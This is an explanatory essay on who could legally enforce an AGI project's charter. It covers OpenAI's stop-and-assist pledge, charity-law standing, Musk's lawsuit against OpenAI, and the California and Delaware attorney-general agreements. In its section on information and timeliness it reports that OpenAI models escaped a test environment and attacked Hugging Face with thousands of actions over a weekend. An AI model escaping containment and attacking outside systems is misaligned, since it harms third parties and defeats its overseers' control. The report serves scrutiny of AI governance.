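# Who could enforce an AGI project's charter from outside?

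## What does an outsider need in order to enforce a charter?

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) project is an effort to build AI that can do most of the work people now do. Some companies running such projects have promised in writing to put safety or the public good before profit. A project's charter is the founding document, or set of binding commitments, that states its mission and the limits on how it may act. The best-known example is the "OpenAI Charter", a single web page published in 2018 by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

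American lawyers also use "charter" for a company's certificate of incorporation, which has legal force because the company files it with a state. OpenAI's Charter is instead a list of principles, and a court would need some further reason to treat it as binding, such as a contract that refers to it or an agreement with a public official. At Anthropic, the two senses overlap. In its Public Benefit Report, Anthropic (2026) gives its charter as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its certificate of incorporation uses nearly the same words.

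### What kind of body is the project?

The law that applies to a charter depends on the project's legal form. One form is a company controlled by a nonprofit. OpenAI clearly had this form until it reorganised in October 2025. The Fletcher School reports that its nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds about a quarter of the stock in the new operating company. The nonprofit also kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

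The new company is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. The board decides how much weight to give each. Anthropic is also a PBC, but no nonprofit controls it.

A government could instead run the project itself, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. The charter would then be a statute or an executive order, which the government could often rewrite. Or several states could build AGI together under a treaty, much as European states founded the physics laboratory CERN. A project of either kind has no shareholders and probably no charity regulator, so constitutional or international law would have to give someone the power to enforce its charter.

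### A promise to help a rival

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it feared the late stages of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore made an unusual commitment, now known as stop-and-assist, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". By AGI, OpenAI meant "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

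So a company promises to stop competing just when AGI is closest. The promise is also very hard to apply. Someone has to judge whether the rival has the right values, takes enough care, and has a better than 50% chance of success, but OpenAI did not say who. Its managers could sincerely conclude, year after year, that no rival had yet qualified.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to stop competing still stands. In an essay on its plans for AGI, OpenAI once cited the clause and a cap on investors' returns as parts of a structure meant to keep its incentives sound. The 2025 reorganisation removed the cap. The clause seems to have survived, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, points out that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles. But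 Euronews (2026) reported in April that a new set of OpenAI principles left the promise out, and in June OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by those principles. The old Charter, including the clause, was still on its website that month. Then on 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that from a commercial perspective competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power, a view that is in some tension with the promise.

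Suppose a careful rival is a year away from AGI and OpenAI keeps racing anyway. The rival has lost help it hoped for, but it can't sue for breach of contract unless OpenAI had already signed one of the case-by-case agreements the Charter mentions. Employees can resign. Customers have little to complain about because they received the products they paid for, and investors would probably welcome the decision. The nonprofit's directors could order the company to keep its word, though most of them also sit on the company's own board. The two attorneys general have the best case, but even they would have to show that a Charter adopted as "principles" creates a duty and not just an aspiration.

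### Why nobody in particular can sue

OpenAI states in its Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a duty to act for someone else's benefit, as when a trustee looks after a child's inheritance. If the trustee spends the money, someone can bring the child's claim to court. Humanity has no such representative. Everyone has the same stake in a safe transition to AGI, so no single person has a claim of their own, and OpenAI named no one in the Charter to bring a claim for everyone.

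Ordinary company law does not let the public enforce a charter. Anthropic's account of its own governance notes that only stockholders have the right to elect, remove and sue directors. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain over the terms on which they deal with a company, but the general public has no contract with the company and so cannot demand payment for the risks it bears. Anthropic concludes that the public benefit corporation form permits directors to weigh the public's interest without making them answerable to the public. This is fairly good evidence, because Anthropic is describing a weakness in a form it chose for itself.

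The people best placed to break the charter also run the organisation. They keep the records, hire the lawyers and decide what to report. Often they can also change the charter's wording, which makes it harder for an outsider to enforce. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, OpenAI revised its mission statement six times in nine years. It dropped the word "safely" during its reorganisation.

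A charter needs a guardian, meaning a person or body outside the project's management that has the task and the legal power to enforce the charter. The guardian must have standing, which is the legal right to bring a particular complaint before a court, and must be able to obtain a remedy. Remedies include an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something), the removal of directors, a veto, a penalty and the withdrawal of supplies.

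### Five candidates

Three kinds of guardian already exist for a project run by a company. State attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states, supervise charities on the public's behalf, and those of California and Delaware used that role to obtain OpenAI's 2025 commitments. Trustees can hold a block of special shares and use it for a stated purpose instead of for profit. The main example is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of the company's board. Shareholders of a public benefit corporation (PBC) can vote out directors who neglect the public benefit and can sometimes sue them, but shareholders also make money when directors neglect it.

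The remaining two matter most when a state runs or shelters the project. A constitutional court can rule that a government has exceeded its powers and order it to stop, but the court has no troops, so it depends on the government to obey. States that have signed a treaty with the project's host state can hold it to the terms. No world police force will back them up, so they rely mainly on withholding resources such as money, staff or computer chips.

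### How far ahead is the project?

These guardians were designed for companies whose activities a regulator or a judge could understand with some expert help. Outsiders may not be able to understand an AGI project that well. The project could open a capability gap, which is a lead in AI large enough that outsiders can no longer match or easily check what it does. It could also gain a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in *Superintelligence* (2014) for a lead so large that its holder could override all opposition, including that of governments. A capability gap would make a guardian's job hard, and a decisive strategic advantage would leave the guardian dependent on the project's willingness to obey.

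Neither describes the end of 2026 very well, but the leading companies do hold models that the public cannot use. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes charts of Anthropic's internal measurements. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, identifies three unreleased models on those charts, from August, September and November. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) gives an internal model's score on Anthropic's capability index as 186.3, against 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best model that the public can use. That gap is about the same as the step from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, a research group, found that open-weight models (those anyone can download and run) had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points, or four months, since January 2026. The two indices are not identical,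 so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a guardian who relied on downloadable models to check Anthropic's work would be two such steps behind the internal model.

More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that unreleased models at both companies were "far more powerful" than the public ones. That suggests a bigger gap than seven points on an index. An average over many benchmarks may hide the abilities that impressed them most, since an unreleased Claude model produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for over 150 years.

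OpenAI's figures are harder to convert into a lead, because they show the pace of progress rather than the distance between private and public models. In November, Pachocki released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so lower is better. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to that record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times faster. The faster pace matters to a guardian because the same delay of a few months now conceals a larger difference in ability.

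Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the delay to grow as well. Releasing a model requires safeguards, legal work and extra training for ordinary users, which slow a company that would rather use the model to build its successor. A public backlash against powerful releases would discourage release further. Patel infers this from incentives rather than measurements, and the one public figure for the gap is still about the size of a single upgrade. But the incentives do seem to favor a longer delay.

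### Five tests for a guardian

A growing lead affects what a guardian can find out, what threats it can make and how quickly it has to act, but not who may sue or who sits on whose board. Any candidate for guardian has to be adequate in all of these respects.

An outsider first needs standing, because without it a court will not hear the complaint. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. These assessors may learn a great deal, but being invited to inspect the company does not give them the right to sue over its mission.

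A guardian needs enough information to discover and understand a breach in time to act. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that today "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". A shareholder who relies on published reports therefore lacks the necessary information. When the evaluation group METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company let it publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that had been most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Sometimes even a lab's managers do not know what is happening inside it. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own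 models were responsible, according to Not For Private Gain, and did so only after Hugging Face had made the attack public.

Independence means that the guardian does not owe its seat, income or loyalty to the people it is supposed to restrain. OpenAI's nonprofit board clearly fails this test, because nine of its 11 directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee, according to the critics' site *OpenAI Report Card*. The board is still of some use. Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee and is one of the two directors not on the company's board, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no pushback. But a delay is a fairly small request, and nobody has yet seen these directors ask the company to give up its lead.

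A guardian has leverage if it can withhold something from the project, or impose something on it, that makes defying the guardian worse for the project than obeying. Leverage differs from a remedy because a court can grant an order that the project then finds it is better off ignoring. A regulator that can only fine the project a few million dollars lacks leverage. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, and a company that expected to reach superintelligence first would pay such a fine without much thought.

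Finally, the guardian has to act before the breach becomes irreversible. A court that needs three years for a trial and an appeal is too slow to enforce a promise triggered by a forecast about the next two years. Even two years may be too slow, since the models that attacked Hugging Face carried out more than 17,000 separate actions over one weekend.

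## Who may sue when a mission belongs to everyone?

Charity law dealt with this problem long before anyone promised to build AGI for humanity. If a merchant leaves money "for the poor of the parish" and the trustee steals it, no individual poor person has the right to sue. English law gave such cases to the attorney general, who sued on the Crown's behalf, and the American states kept the arrangement. Each state's attorney general enforces charitable purposes for the public, and by default nobody else has standing, including people who care about a charity's mission or hope to benefit from it one day.

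Courts keep members of the public from suing mainly to protect the charity. A charity that serves the public has millions of possible plaintiffs, and if all of them could sue, its money would go to lawyers. Two courts might order it to do opposite things. A single public official can decide which breaches are worth a lawsuit and settle on everyone's behalf. But that official may be busy, badly informed or reluctant to fight a large local employer, so courts and legislatures have made exceptions.

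### Who else can get into court?

A charity's own directors or trustees have the strongest claim. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), a minority of a Californian college's trustees sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. Until then, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California, but the state's supreme court let the trustees sue. According to *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling by the federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers available on FindLaw, the court saw no policy against "supplementing the Attorney General's power". It also thought trustees unlikely to burden a charity with too many lawsuits, because they are few and already have a duty to manage it. The college still lost its original mission, and is now the medical school of the University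 of California, Irvine.

A director can use this exception only if they are in office when the suit begins, and a majority can often vote a dissenter off the board before they sue. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a director who lost her seat during a lawsuit continue it. But OpenAI (2025), in a motion to end Elon Musk's lawsuit before trial, cited the same decision for the rule that past directors cannot sue. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman in November 2023, and they lost their seats when he returned a few days later, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Under the rule OpenAI cited, they also lost their standing to sue, at the time when they had the most to complain about.

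An outsider can also ask to become a relator, a private person who sues with the attorney general's permission and usually pays the costs. That permission is the only real requirement. California's attorney general refused Musk's application in April 2025.

Courts may also let people with a "special interest" in a charity sue. They usually look for a small, well-defined group that has more at stake than the general public. In *Hooker v. Edes Home* (1990), the District of Columbia's highest court let elderly women who were eligible for a charitable home challenge a plan to close it. An AGI project's mission fits this test very badly because the group it is meant to benefit, "all of humanity," includes everyone. Employees know much more than the public about whether a lab is keeping its promises, but knowledge alone does not give them standing. When a group of former OpenAI employees wanted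 to support Musk's lawsuit, they had to offer the court a brief as outsiders to the case.

Courts disagree most about donors. In *Herzog Foundation v. University of Bridgeport* (1997), a foundation had paid for scholarships in medical subjects, and the university then closed its nursing school. Connecticut's supreme court ruled that the foundation could not sue because it had not reserved a right to enforce the gift when it made it. A New York appeals court reached the opposite result in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center* (2001). Brinkley Smithers had promised the hospital $10 million for an alcoholism treatment centre, and the hospital later decided to sell the centre's building. The attorney general settled with the hospital on terms that Smithers's widow thought too weak. The court held that the conditions Smithers had attached to the money were enough to let her sue for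 his estate, reasoning that a donor is better placed than an attorney general to watch over a particular gift.

In *L.B. Research and Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), a California appeals court let a donor sue over a chair it had endowed in heart and chest surgery. The gift's terms would move the money to another medical school if UCLA did not meet them. The decision became important when Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, asked a federal court in California to enforce OpenAI's mission.

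### Musk against OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015, left its board in February 2018 and made his last payment to it in September 2020. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI. He filed the lawsuit in state court in February 2024, withdrew it that June, the day before a hearing, and filed again in federal court in August.

Musk and xAI eventually brought 26 claims, including racketeering and false advertising, and Gonzalez Rogers dismissed about half of them early on. The central claim was breach of charitable trust. Musk said the donations came on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and publish its technology as open source, and that OpenAI had then moved its staff and inventions into a for-profit company. The Daily Journal reported that Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. A second claim, unjust enrichment,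 was that OpenAI and its leaders had kept benefits they had no fair right to. Musk also accused Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of helping with the breach.

Musk wanted the court to remove Altman and Greg Brockman from their posts, undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay as much as $150 billion to OpenAI's nonprofit.

In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's reorganisation while the case went on. She called it a "toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she offered an expedited trial on that claim because of the public interest at stake, and according to Fortune (2025), she seemed inclined to stop the conversion if a trust did exist. She thought the whole case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

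### Can a donor enforce a charter?

OpenAI then asked for summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial when no important fact is in dispute. It argued that in California a donor can sue only if they have a right to get the money back, which Musk had disclaimed. It read the UCLA case as depending on such a right. The 1959 edition of the Restatement of Trusts, a summary of American law that courts often follow, also supported OpenAI's position. It expressly denied standing to the person who created a charitable trust.

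Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument in January 2026. The 2012 edition of the Restatement lists a trust's creator among those who may sue, and she found that California's courts generally follow the newer text. She also noted that the money in the UCLA case would have gone to another medical school, not back to the donor. OpenAI had argued that no California court had endorsed this change to the Restatement, and it may be right. The judge relied on the courts' general practice of following the newer text, though they had not ruled directly on this clause.

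Musk had also given the money indirectly, through donor-advised funds and another charity. A donor-advised fund legally owns the gifts it receives. The donor gets an immediate tax deduction but can then only recommend where the money goes. OpenAI argued that Musk had therefore given up any legal interest in the money. The judge disagreed, partly because the intermediaries had always passed the money on as Musk advised. She worried that ruling otherwise would leave a large share of charitable trusts without a donor able to enforce them.

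The argument that matters most for charters was about general-purpose gifts. A charity must already use all its assets for the purposes in its founding documents, so OpenAI argued that a donor who asks for nothing more has attached no condition and created no trust. Oddly, this would let someone who endows a single professorship sue over it, but not let someone who gives $38 million because of a charity's mission sue over the mission. Gonzalez Rogers thought a condition could count even if it overlapped with the mission, as when someone donates to a research hospital for medical research. Whether Musk had attached the two conditions was a question for trial.

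This is the most favourable ruling yet for a donor who wants to hold an AGI project to its charter. But California's courts could reject it, because a federal trial judge's reading of state law does not bind them.

### A verdict about dates

The trial began in late April 2026. Gonzalez Rogers separated liability from remedies and gave the jury only an advisory role, according to the Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. On 18 May, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that they deliberated for less than two hours and that their verdict interrupted a hearing on remedies. The judge adopted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

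A plaintiff had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, normally counted from the day the plaintiff learned or should have learned of the breach. For a lawsuit filed in August 2024, that day could normally be no earlier than August 2021. Musk claimed he grasped the full extent of the change only when Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion investment it agreed to in January 2023. OpenAI pointed to much earlier signs. Altman had sent Musk the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which made it hard for him to argue that he hadn't known.

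The verdict form described by The Decoder (2026) shows that the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether Altman and Brockman had breached it. Both sides nevertheless treated the verdict as a judgment on the other's honesty, which a finding about dates does not support. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the lawsuit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. In a post quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, Musk dismissed it as "a calendar technicality" and insisted that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity.

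The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* says the verdict left open whether donors to nonprofit AI labs have standing. The jury didn't decide that question, but the judge had already ruled in January that they do. No higher court has ruled on it.

Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (Swift, 2026) reported that by 26 May the appeal was in preparation, along with a possible second phase of the case on antitrust claims. Appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers said that substantial evidence supported this one. An appeal also carries a risk for other donors, because OpenAI could defend the dismissal by arguing that Musk never had standing. If the Ninth Circuit agreed, it would overturn the January ruling.

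### When does a slow breach begin?

OpenAI became a largely commercial company in steps. The table lists the main ones and the deadline for a donor to sue over each, assuming that each step was a separate breach and that the donor learned of it immediately.

| Date | Step | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | OpenAI announces a for-profit subsidiary with capped returns | March 2022 |
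| July 2019 | Microsoft invests $1 billion | July 2022 |
| September 2020 | News reports say Microsoft has an exclusive licence to GPT-3 | September 2023 |
| March 2021 | Microsoft invests another $2 billion | March 2024 |
| January 2023 | Microsoft agrees to invest $10 billion | January 2026 |
| October 2025 | OpenAI becomes a public benefit corporation | October 2028 |

A donor who sued in 2019 would have had a weak case. The nonprofit still controlled the subsidiary, investors' returns were capped, and Altman had told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit". OpenAI could reasonably have said that it had found a way to pay for its mission. Much of what made the change look serious came out later, including that the cap was above $250 billion and that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new company. Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence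 that Altman had told Musk either fact. By the time the pattern was obvious, the deadline to sue over its early stages had passed.

Musk is an imperfect example of this trap because he could have sued by 2021. He had lawyers, had received the 2018 terms, and had complained in public in 2020. An ordinary donor who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have had a better excuse for suing late, but much less money for a lawsuit.

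Time limits exist because witnesses forget and people build on arrangements that nobody has challenged. By 2024 investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI's structure, and employees had made plans that depended on its shares. California's courts relax these limits in some cases. In *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013), the state's supreme court treated each of a series of overcharges as a new wrong with its own deadline. This works well for a monthly bill but less well for a charity's transformation, because the charity can describe each later step as a consequence of the first, which nobody challenged in time. California also gives its attorney general ten years to enforce a charitable trust, so in March 2026 the attorney general could still have sued over a subsidiary announced in March 2019.

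A breach of OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise would be even harder to date. A plaintiff who sued in the first year that OpenAI found no rival qualified could show only a difference of opinion, but one who waited until the fifth such year would be told they should have objected in the first.

### Should courts let more people sue?

Private plaintiffs can uncover evidence that might otherwise stay hidden. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which included the words "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", written shortly after he assured Musk of support for the nonprofit structure. They also obtained a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The trial put OpenAI's leaders on the witness stand and produced the testimony about its safety committee. An attorney general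 can demand documents too, but they may never become public if the investigation ends in a settlement.

Outsiders who lack standing to sue can do little more than petition officials. In April 2025, a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI sent a long rebuttal, but the petitioners could not make it answer them in court.

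The main argument against wider standing is that rivals will abuse it, and Musk seems to be the kind of plaintiff its opponents feared. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI accused Musk of a campaign of harassment and called his $97.4 billion bid for its nonprofit that February a sham. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of stealing trade secrets. A different federal judge dismissed that case in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former engineer to take them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). By August, xAI had asked the Ninth Circuit to revive it. In the charity case, Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's nonprofit. But xAI would have gained from the other remedies, because OpenAI would struggle to raise money after losing its chief executive and its corporate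 structure.

But a selfish motive doesn't make a claim false. Brockman's notes are equally good evidence whoever obtained them. Rivals are also among the few with enough money and technical knowledge to sue a company valued at $852 billion. A spiteful donor's lawsuit might bankrupt a small hospital, but OpenAI was able to reorganise itself in the middle of this one. The danger of a rival's suit is mostly in the remedy, which a judge can control. Gonzalez Rogers kept the choice of remedies for herself, and could have found a breach without giving Musk everything he asked for.

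A more serious difficulty is that a donor's suit can conflict with the attorney general's decisions. Musk wanted the court to undo the reorganisation that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had accepted in exchange for OpenAI's 2025 commitments. The Next Web points out that a victory would have put those safety conditions in doubt, so a donor suing for the mission could have undone what public officials had just obtained for it. The relator system avoids this because the attorney general decides whether the suit goes ahead, but it also lets an attorney general who has made a poor bargain block challenges to it.

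The case for letting a few more plaintiffs sue seems stronger than the case for leaving enforcement almost entirely to the attorney general, provided that the court hears from the attorney general before choosing a remedy. Barring all competitors from suing would be a mistake, particularly for an AGI project. If OpenAI broke its promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it, that rival would be the first to know and would have the most reason to sue.

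## What can a state attorney general make an AI company do?

An attorney general can investigate a charity without anyone's permission, but needs a judge to force it to do almost anything else. In California the office can demand a charity's records and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify. If it finds a breach, it can ask a court to issue an injunction, make insiders return money they took, or remove directors who acted dishonestly or grossly abused their authority. Most cases end earlier, when the charity agrees to change something and the office agrees not to sue.

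These powers also cover a charity's assets. A coalition that petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over OpenAI's assets wanted him to make OpenAI transfer billions of dollars to other nonprofits. It relied on *Lynch v. Spilman* (1967) for the rule that a Californian charity must use all its assets for charitable purposes, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*. The coalition's model for the transfer, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, was the California Wellness Foundation, which received its endowment in the 1990s when the health insurer Health Net became a for-profit company.

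OpenAI's nonprofit answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, whose charitable trust law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". She can therefore bring a claim on humanity's behalf, though only the voters of Delaware, a state of about a million people, elect her.

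### How Pennsylvania stopped the sale of Hershey

If a charity controls a company, an attorney general can influence the company through the charity. In 2002 a trust that supported a school for poor children held about 77% of the votes at Hershey Foods, the chocolate maker. More than half of the trust's money was in the company, and in July it became public that the trustees wanted to sell it. A sale would have reduced the school's dependence on one company, and the office of Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, had encouraged the trustees to diversify. But the people of Hershey feared for their jobs, and Fisher was running for governor. He went to the local court, and on 4 September a judge barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale without the court's approval. Two weeks later they rejected a $12.5 billion offer from Wrigley, the chewing-gum company.

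Fisher did not have to prove that a sale would break the terms of the trust. The appeals court that upheld the injunction accepted that an attorney general may challenge even a decision the trustees have the power to make, if it could harm the public. Courts in California and Delaware need not follow a Pennsylvania ruling, but this is roughly the most an attorney general can do. Fisher got his injunction quickly, about six weeks after the first news of the sale, largely because the trustees were planning a single transaction that a judge could forbid in advance.

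It is less clear that Fisher protected the charity. Klick and Sitkoff (2008) estimated in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* that blocking the sale cost Hershey's shareholders, the largest of which was the school's trust, about $2.7 billion. Fisher seems to have used a power meant for the school's benefit to protect the town's voters instead.

### What did OpenAI promise?

The attorneys general could also oppose OpenAI's reorganisation. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a PBC and leave the nonprofit as a separate philanthropy with no control over it. Jennings had already opened a review that October, with help from outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. By her department's account, OpenAI changed its plan and kept the nonprofit in charge after she and Bonta pressed it to. They then negotiated the new plan for months. On 27 October 2025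 OpenAI's nonprofit signed the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), and a day later Jennings issued a Statement of No Objection on similar terms. In exchange for these restructuring agreements, neither official would oppose the reorganisation.

The nonprofit controls the company through special shares, called Class N. While it holds them, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create other shares that carry a vote on directors. But the nonprofit's board can give up the Class N shares, and nearly all its members also sit on the company's board. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), ordinary shareholders can also remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months with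 two-thirds of their votes, which might worry a director who kept putting the mission first.

On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission and may not weigh shareholders' potential losses. The critics value this concession most, but it applies only to those issues, and OpenAI has not publicly explained what they include. Lobbying against a safety law probably doesn't count. A decision to keep racing a careful rival might, because the stop-and-assist promise is itself about safety, but OpenAI could just as easily call that decision business strategy.

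The California agreement's wording on the OpenAI Charter is surprisingly weak. It says the company "will publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Jennings's department described this as a commitment to use those principles, and one of her lawyers called the Charter a key concession. But OpenAI could argue that it meets its commitment to California by keeping the Charter on its website. Not For Private Gain concedes that the stop-and-assist promise would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't there.

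The Safety and Security Committee is part of the nonprofit. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend the company's board meetings and see the information its directors see. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a model's risks or halt its release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee a right to approve safety decisions. The attorney general gets a copy of that contract, but OpenAI has not published it.

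The attorney general's own rights are mostly rights to be informed. Senior people from the company must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year. The nonprofit must give Bonta at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or moving either headquarters out of California. Bonta can't veto any of these, but 21 days is probably enough time to ask a judge for a temporary order.

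Bonta can also hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only for transactions that require notice, such as a sale of the company. The clause doesn't require the nonprofit to pay for experts to find out why a model escaped from a test, though such help would be very useful to an official trying to understand a frontier model.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement?

The California agreement sets no fine for a breach, no deadline for fixing one, and no automatic loss of anything OpenAI gained. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, where Bonta could ask a judge to order OpenAI to do what it promised. Or he could treat the breach as a sign that the nonprofit's directors have neglected their duties and use his ordinary powers over charities, all of which he kept. According to Not For Private Gain, the two agreements let the attorneys general intervene if, for example,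 the safety committee allows the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

The agreement is between the attorney general and the nonprofit, and the company is not a party. If the company violates its terms, the attorney general therefore has to complain that the nonprofit failed to control the company. This reaches the people who train the models only indirectly, though in practice most of the nonprofit's directors also run the company.

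Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, so if OpenAI hid something important, he could try to challenge the reorganisation itself. But investors have since put in another $122 billion, and a judge would hesitate to undo the reorganisation now. The attorneys general had much more leverage before October 2025, because OpenAI could not safely reorganise until they agreed not to object.

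They may get some of it back. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and companies preparing to do that dislike unresolved disputes with regulators. The Economic Security Project publicly called on Bonta to revisit the agreement before the offering. Teri Olle, who directs its California branch, warned that until he did, the matter would remain a liability for OpenAI's current and future investors. The argument is fairly shrewd because it appeals to people the company has to please.

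### A year of compliance

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain published a commitment-by-commitment audit of the agreements. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI, another advocacy group. All five had opposed the reorganisation, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found reason to.

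| Grade | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters in California; Class N control; Charter still published |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Meetings with the attorneys general; safety committee's right of approval |
| Partially compliant | 1 | Reducing risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | Conflict-of-interest policies and board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Mission-only safety decisions; resources for the nonprofit; independent directors |
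| To be determined | 2 | A second director who serves only the nonprofit; first annual report |

The eight "presumed" grades may be the most informative. The auditors gave this grade when they found neither signs of a breach nor proof of compliance. They could not learn whether the quarterly meetings took place or what was discussed. The attorneys general presumably can find out, but the public has to trust that they are asking good questions.

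OpenAI scored best on commitments that it can keep by changing nothing, such as not moving its headquarters. Its compliance is doubtful on those that require judgment or money. For instance, the agreement lets the company's own board decide which of its directors are independent. The auditors found that six of the nonprofit's ten directors had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, so at least two of those six had to count as independent for the company to meet its promise of an independent majority.

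The safety committee has made two formal requests to delay models. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had also caused other delays by asking for more data before a final review. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which models these were or what worried the committee. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the auditors could find no staff who work on overseeing the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". This is a strange way to describe the nonprofit, because its main legal purpose under the agreements is to check the company on safety.

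The nonprofit also has a financial reason to hurry. It will receive extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee's decisions about releasing models. The effect on any one decision is probably small. But the directors who are supposed to ignore shareholders' interests when they decide safety questions work for the nonprofit, which is one of the largest shareholders.

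The auditors also criticized OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. It was 17 months old and did not mention the committee's power to stop a release. OpenAI had intended to update it before any model reached the "critical" level of danger, but had not done so when it decided that its Astra models might have reached that level in hacking.

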